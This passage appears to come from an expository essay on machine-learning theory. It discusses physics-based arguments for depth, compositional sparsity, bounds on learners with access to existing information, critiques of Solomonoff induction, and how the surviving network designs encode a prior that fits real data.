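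Lin and colleagues list several properties of physical systems that keep the number of parameters small. Their example is a series of air-pressure readings from a microphone. The log probability of a recording with 1,000 readings can be written as a polynomial in those readings. The basic equations of physics are mostly polynomials of degree two to four. A general polynomial of degree two in 1,000 readings has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading interacts directly only with its neighbours in time, a few thousand coefficients are enough. If the same rules also apply at every moment, the number falls to three.

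Depth helps because many processes happen in stages. For example, about ten numbers describe the early universe's overall composition. These determine the pattern of its density, which shapes the radiation that reaches us, and our galaxy and the telescope then add noise. The final dataset may contain a trillion measurements. Lin and colleagues prove that the original causes can be worked out from the data one stage at a time without losing any information the data still contain, so a network with layers for successive stages suits the task. A shallow network can need far more units. To multiply 20 numbers, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^20 units, or about a million. A deep network can multiply them in pairs using four units for each multiplication, 76 in all, plus some to carry numbers forward.

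Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this structure is fragile, because a simple process can produce very complicated data if we can't observe some of the variables or see only a scrambled version of them. Text is a long way from the equations of physics, and they say only that drawings, text and music should resemble natural data much more than they resemble random functions. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the functions that matter are those that recognise a dog from pixels, not simply those of low polynomial degree, and that we need to explain how networks find them. The review *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) suggests that physics may not make every question about the world local, and that local methods may just be good enough for the questions that mattered in evolution.

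Tomaso Poggio and colleagues have since developed an argument that doesn't depend on physics. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) calls a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from parts that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of parts grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs to the whole function. It proves that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property, because such a calculation translates into a circuit of small gates. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a version of this result for any fixed precision.

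To approximate a function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a deep network with the same structure as the function needs a number of weights proportional to d/ε². A network with one hidden layer may need a number proportional to 1/ε^d. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 10 billion weights, ignoring constants.

But all efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse, so we can't use sparsity to work out which of them are likely. PARITY is sparse, since one can compute it by combining a running answer with one bit at a time, yet random transformers almost never compute it on long strings. Sparsity also doesn't make a function learnable. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich and others that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and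 outputs. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Text may avoid part of this problem because it often includes intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if the learner gets training data for each of its simple parts. If every example of PARITY also listed the running answer after each bit, the learner would only need to learn a rule with two inputs. Worked sums and written proofs provide similar help. This helps explain why text is learnable, but it explains less about the transformer's prior, under which attention rarely concentrates on the few tokens that matter.

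These arguments are about how many weights a network needs to represent a function. They are relevant to the prior only through the free weights discussed earlier, and they don't require the weights to be Gaussian.

### Predictors within reach

Ebtekar and colleagues follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz in asking which predictors people could actually use, rather than assuming that the world is simple. People have no way to obtain most mathematically possible predictors, such as one whose code contains next year's sports results. A sensible learner only needs to do about as well as the accessible predictors, meaning those that someone could obtain with short instructions, given everything they already have.

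A person's "information vantage point" is the information they already have. The more they have, the shorter the instructions they need. For instance, you could send someone *Hamlet* as the whole text, a compressed file or a command that downloads it, but a reader who has memorised the play needs only the title.

To make this precise, Ebtekar and colleagues use the universal prior but let every program read a store q that holds all the existing information. They then compare this learner with an arbitrary rival on arbitrary data:

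learner's loss − rival's loss ≤ I + constant.

Here I is the information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is already in q, defined as the reduction in the learner's loss if the learner could also read that code.

This improves on the mixture bound, under which the learner's extra loss relative to a rival is limited by the length of the rival's program. If that program includes a million random bits unrelated to the data, the mixture bound allows the learner to lose a million bits more than the rival, while the new bound allows only a constant.

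A second theorem shows that nobody can create such information from nothing. If a program of r bits generates a predictor, possibly using coin flips, the predictor contains on average at most about r bits of new information about the data. The probability of exceeding this limit by s bits through luck is at most 2^(−s). So to beat the learner by 1,000 bits, a designer would have to put in about 1,000 bits of relevant information or be extremely lucky.

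The theorems don't guarantee good predictions. If the future has no pattern, the learner will fail, but so will every other predictor we could build. This is a respectable answer to No Free Lunch, but the learner needs unlimited computing time, and the claim that no engineer can do better assumes that all physical processes, including engineers, are computable. The guarantee also covers only log loss. If a learner must answer yes or no and loses a point for each mistake, some sequence will make it wrong every time, even though either "always yes" or "always no" would be right on at least half of that sequence.

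The result limits how much more the ideal learner loses than a Bayesian transformer. The reverse bound would be more useful for justifying a Gaussian prior over weights, but it still depends on the unproved conjecture about replacing programs with networks. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs and what this would mean for practical training. They also don't settle how much of the transformer's design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

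### Doubts about the universal prior

Solomonoff's prior serves as an ideal in both the compressibility and accessibility arguments. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg questions how much we can infer about real learners from this prior.

The earlier worry about choosing a measure of simplicity applies to program length too, because program length depends on the language. Two universal computers agree on complexity only up to a constant, and for any particular dataset we can choose computers that make that constant as large as we like. We could design a universal computer that runs the cubic from the 19-point example when it reads a single 0, and needs a million extra bits before it runs anything else. On that computer, the cubic is the simplest function. More generally, any prior favours short descriptions in some language, because we can give each hypothesis a code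 whose length is the negative log of its probability.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the store q can contain every language people actually use. Choosing one of a thousand languages then takes only about ten bits. This deals with the problem of contrived computers. But people developed those languages to describe this world, so the learner's measure of simplicity now includes some of what people have learned about it.

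Sterkenburg's second doubt starts from an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit at every step, even though a simple program can produce the sequence. So no predictor that we can run will eventually learn every computable pattern, and Solomonoff's learner can do so only because no computer can run it.

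Defenders of Solomonoff induction call it a gold standard for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method approximates it for some choice of universal computer and some limits on time and memory, so we learn nothing about a transformer from the fact that it does. Any such approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

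He also doubts that the preference for short programs contributes much to the success of Solomonoff's learner. The proof that the learner eventually predicts well requires only that every hypothesis in a very large class has some positive probability, and one can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length. This objection is weaker when data are limited, because the size of those probabilities then determines how much error the learner accumulates before it predicts well.

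Sterkenburg applies this criticism to Mingard and colleagues' work on small networks. He finds it interesting, and possibly important, that their prior resembles one based on a common compression method and suits real data. But he thinks the next step is to ask which kinds of data this bias suits. Teney and colleagues have made a start on this for transformers by testing tuned designs on other tasks.

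### Designs that survived

A more ordinary explanation is that researchers tried many designs and kept the ones that worked. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, networks with very wide Gaussian priors over their weights did badly on simple targets, and a developer who had tried such a setting would have dropped it. Today's architectures and initialisation scales result from years of such decisions. The prior therefore carries some information about images and text, although nobody wrote it down as a belief about the world.

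The choice of a design can't convey much information, however. Picking one out of 100 million conveys at most 26.6 bits. Goldblum and colleagues use this number of designs to show how little data such a choice requires. If researchers pick the design that does best on 20,000 held-out examples, its accuracy on new data will, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured accuracy. They also mention a nearly state-of-the-art image network whose code fits into 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character. A language has far too many details to fit into so short a design.

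A little information can still make a huge difference. A learner that averaged over all 100 million designs, with equal prior probability for each, would lose at most 26.6 bits more than the best design. The best design could easily lose billions fewer bits than a typical one. So selection can explain why the prior fits the world well, if at least one of the designs people tried was good. If researchers had drawn their candidates from all possible functions with equal probability, selection would have achieved nothing, as in the toy model of evolution.

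Selection therefore explains why the prior fits the world, but it doesn't justify the prior to someone who knows nothing about the world. Expecting a design to keep working because it has worked before assumes that future problems will resemble past ones, and No Free Lunch implies that we can't derive this assumption. Nobody chooses a language model in total ignorance, though, and a long record of success is good evidence for anyone who already trusts experience. The record mainly supports using the design on tasks like those it covers, so we should expect the prior to fit less well where researchers selected less. The poorer results on tabular data and long copying tasks are consistent with this.

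Some evidence suggests that the surviving designs work well beyond the tasks on which researchers chose them. Convolutional networks replaced hand-made image features, and transformers, which have even weaker built-in assumptions about images, have since largely replaced convolutional networks. Designs for different kinds of data have become more alike, whereas we would expect them to have diverged if selection had only fitted each one to its own benchmark. Larger datasets may partly explain this convergence, since they reduce the need for specialised assumptions.

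Survival also isn't evidence for the Gaussian specifically, because researchers selected whole systems, including the optimiser and the hardware. They adopted schemes such as Xavier initialisation largely because these keep signals and gradients at a workable size from layer to layer. A weight distribution could survive because it makes training easy, even if another would be a better prior for a Bayesian learner.

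### Why cheap predictors exist

All of these explanations work only if there are accurate predictors that don't need too much code or computation. If there were none, neither a good prior nor years of selection would help. Bushnaq's bound for programs with limited time and memory depends on the same condition. He thinks some problems probably have no efficient predictor, but notes that people predict many real things quite well with a feasible amount of computation. "Why that is, I don't know," he writes. He suggests it may be related to why so much of the world "seems to abstract well".

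A gas is a familiar example of such abstraction. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but we can predict its pressure from its temperature and the amount of air without tracking any of them. Lin and colleagues mention a general reason why this happens in physics, which is that the more complicated terms in the equations tend to become negligible when we observe only large-scale quantities. Nobody has derived a comparable result for text, where a single word can change the meaning of everything that follows.
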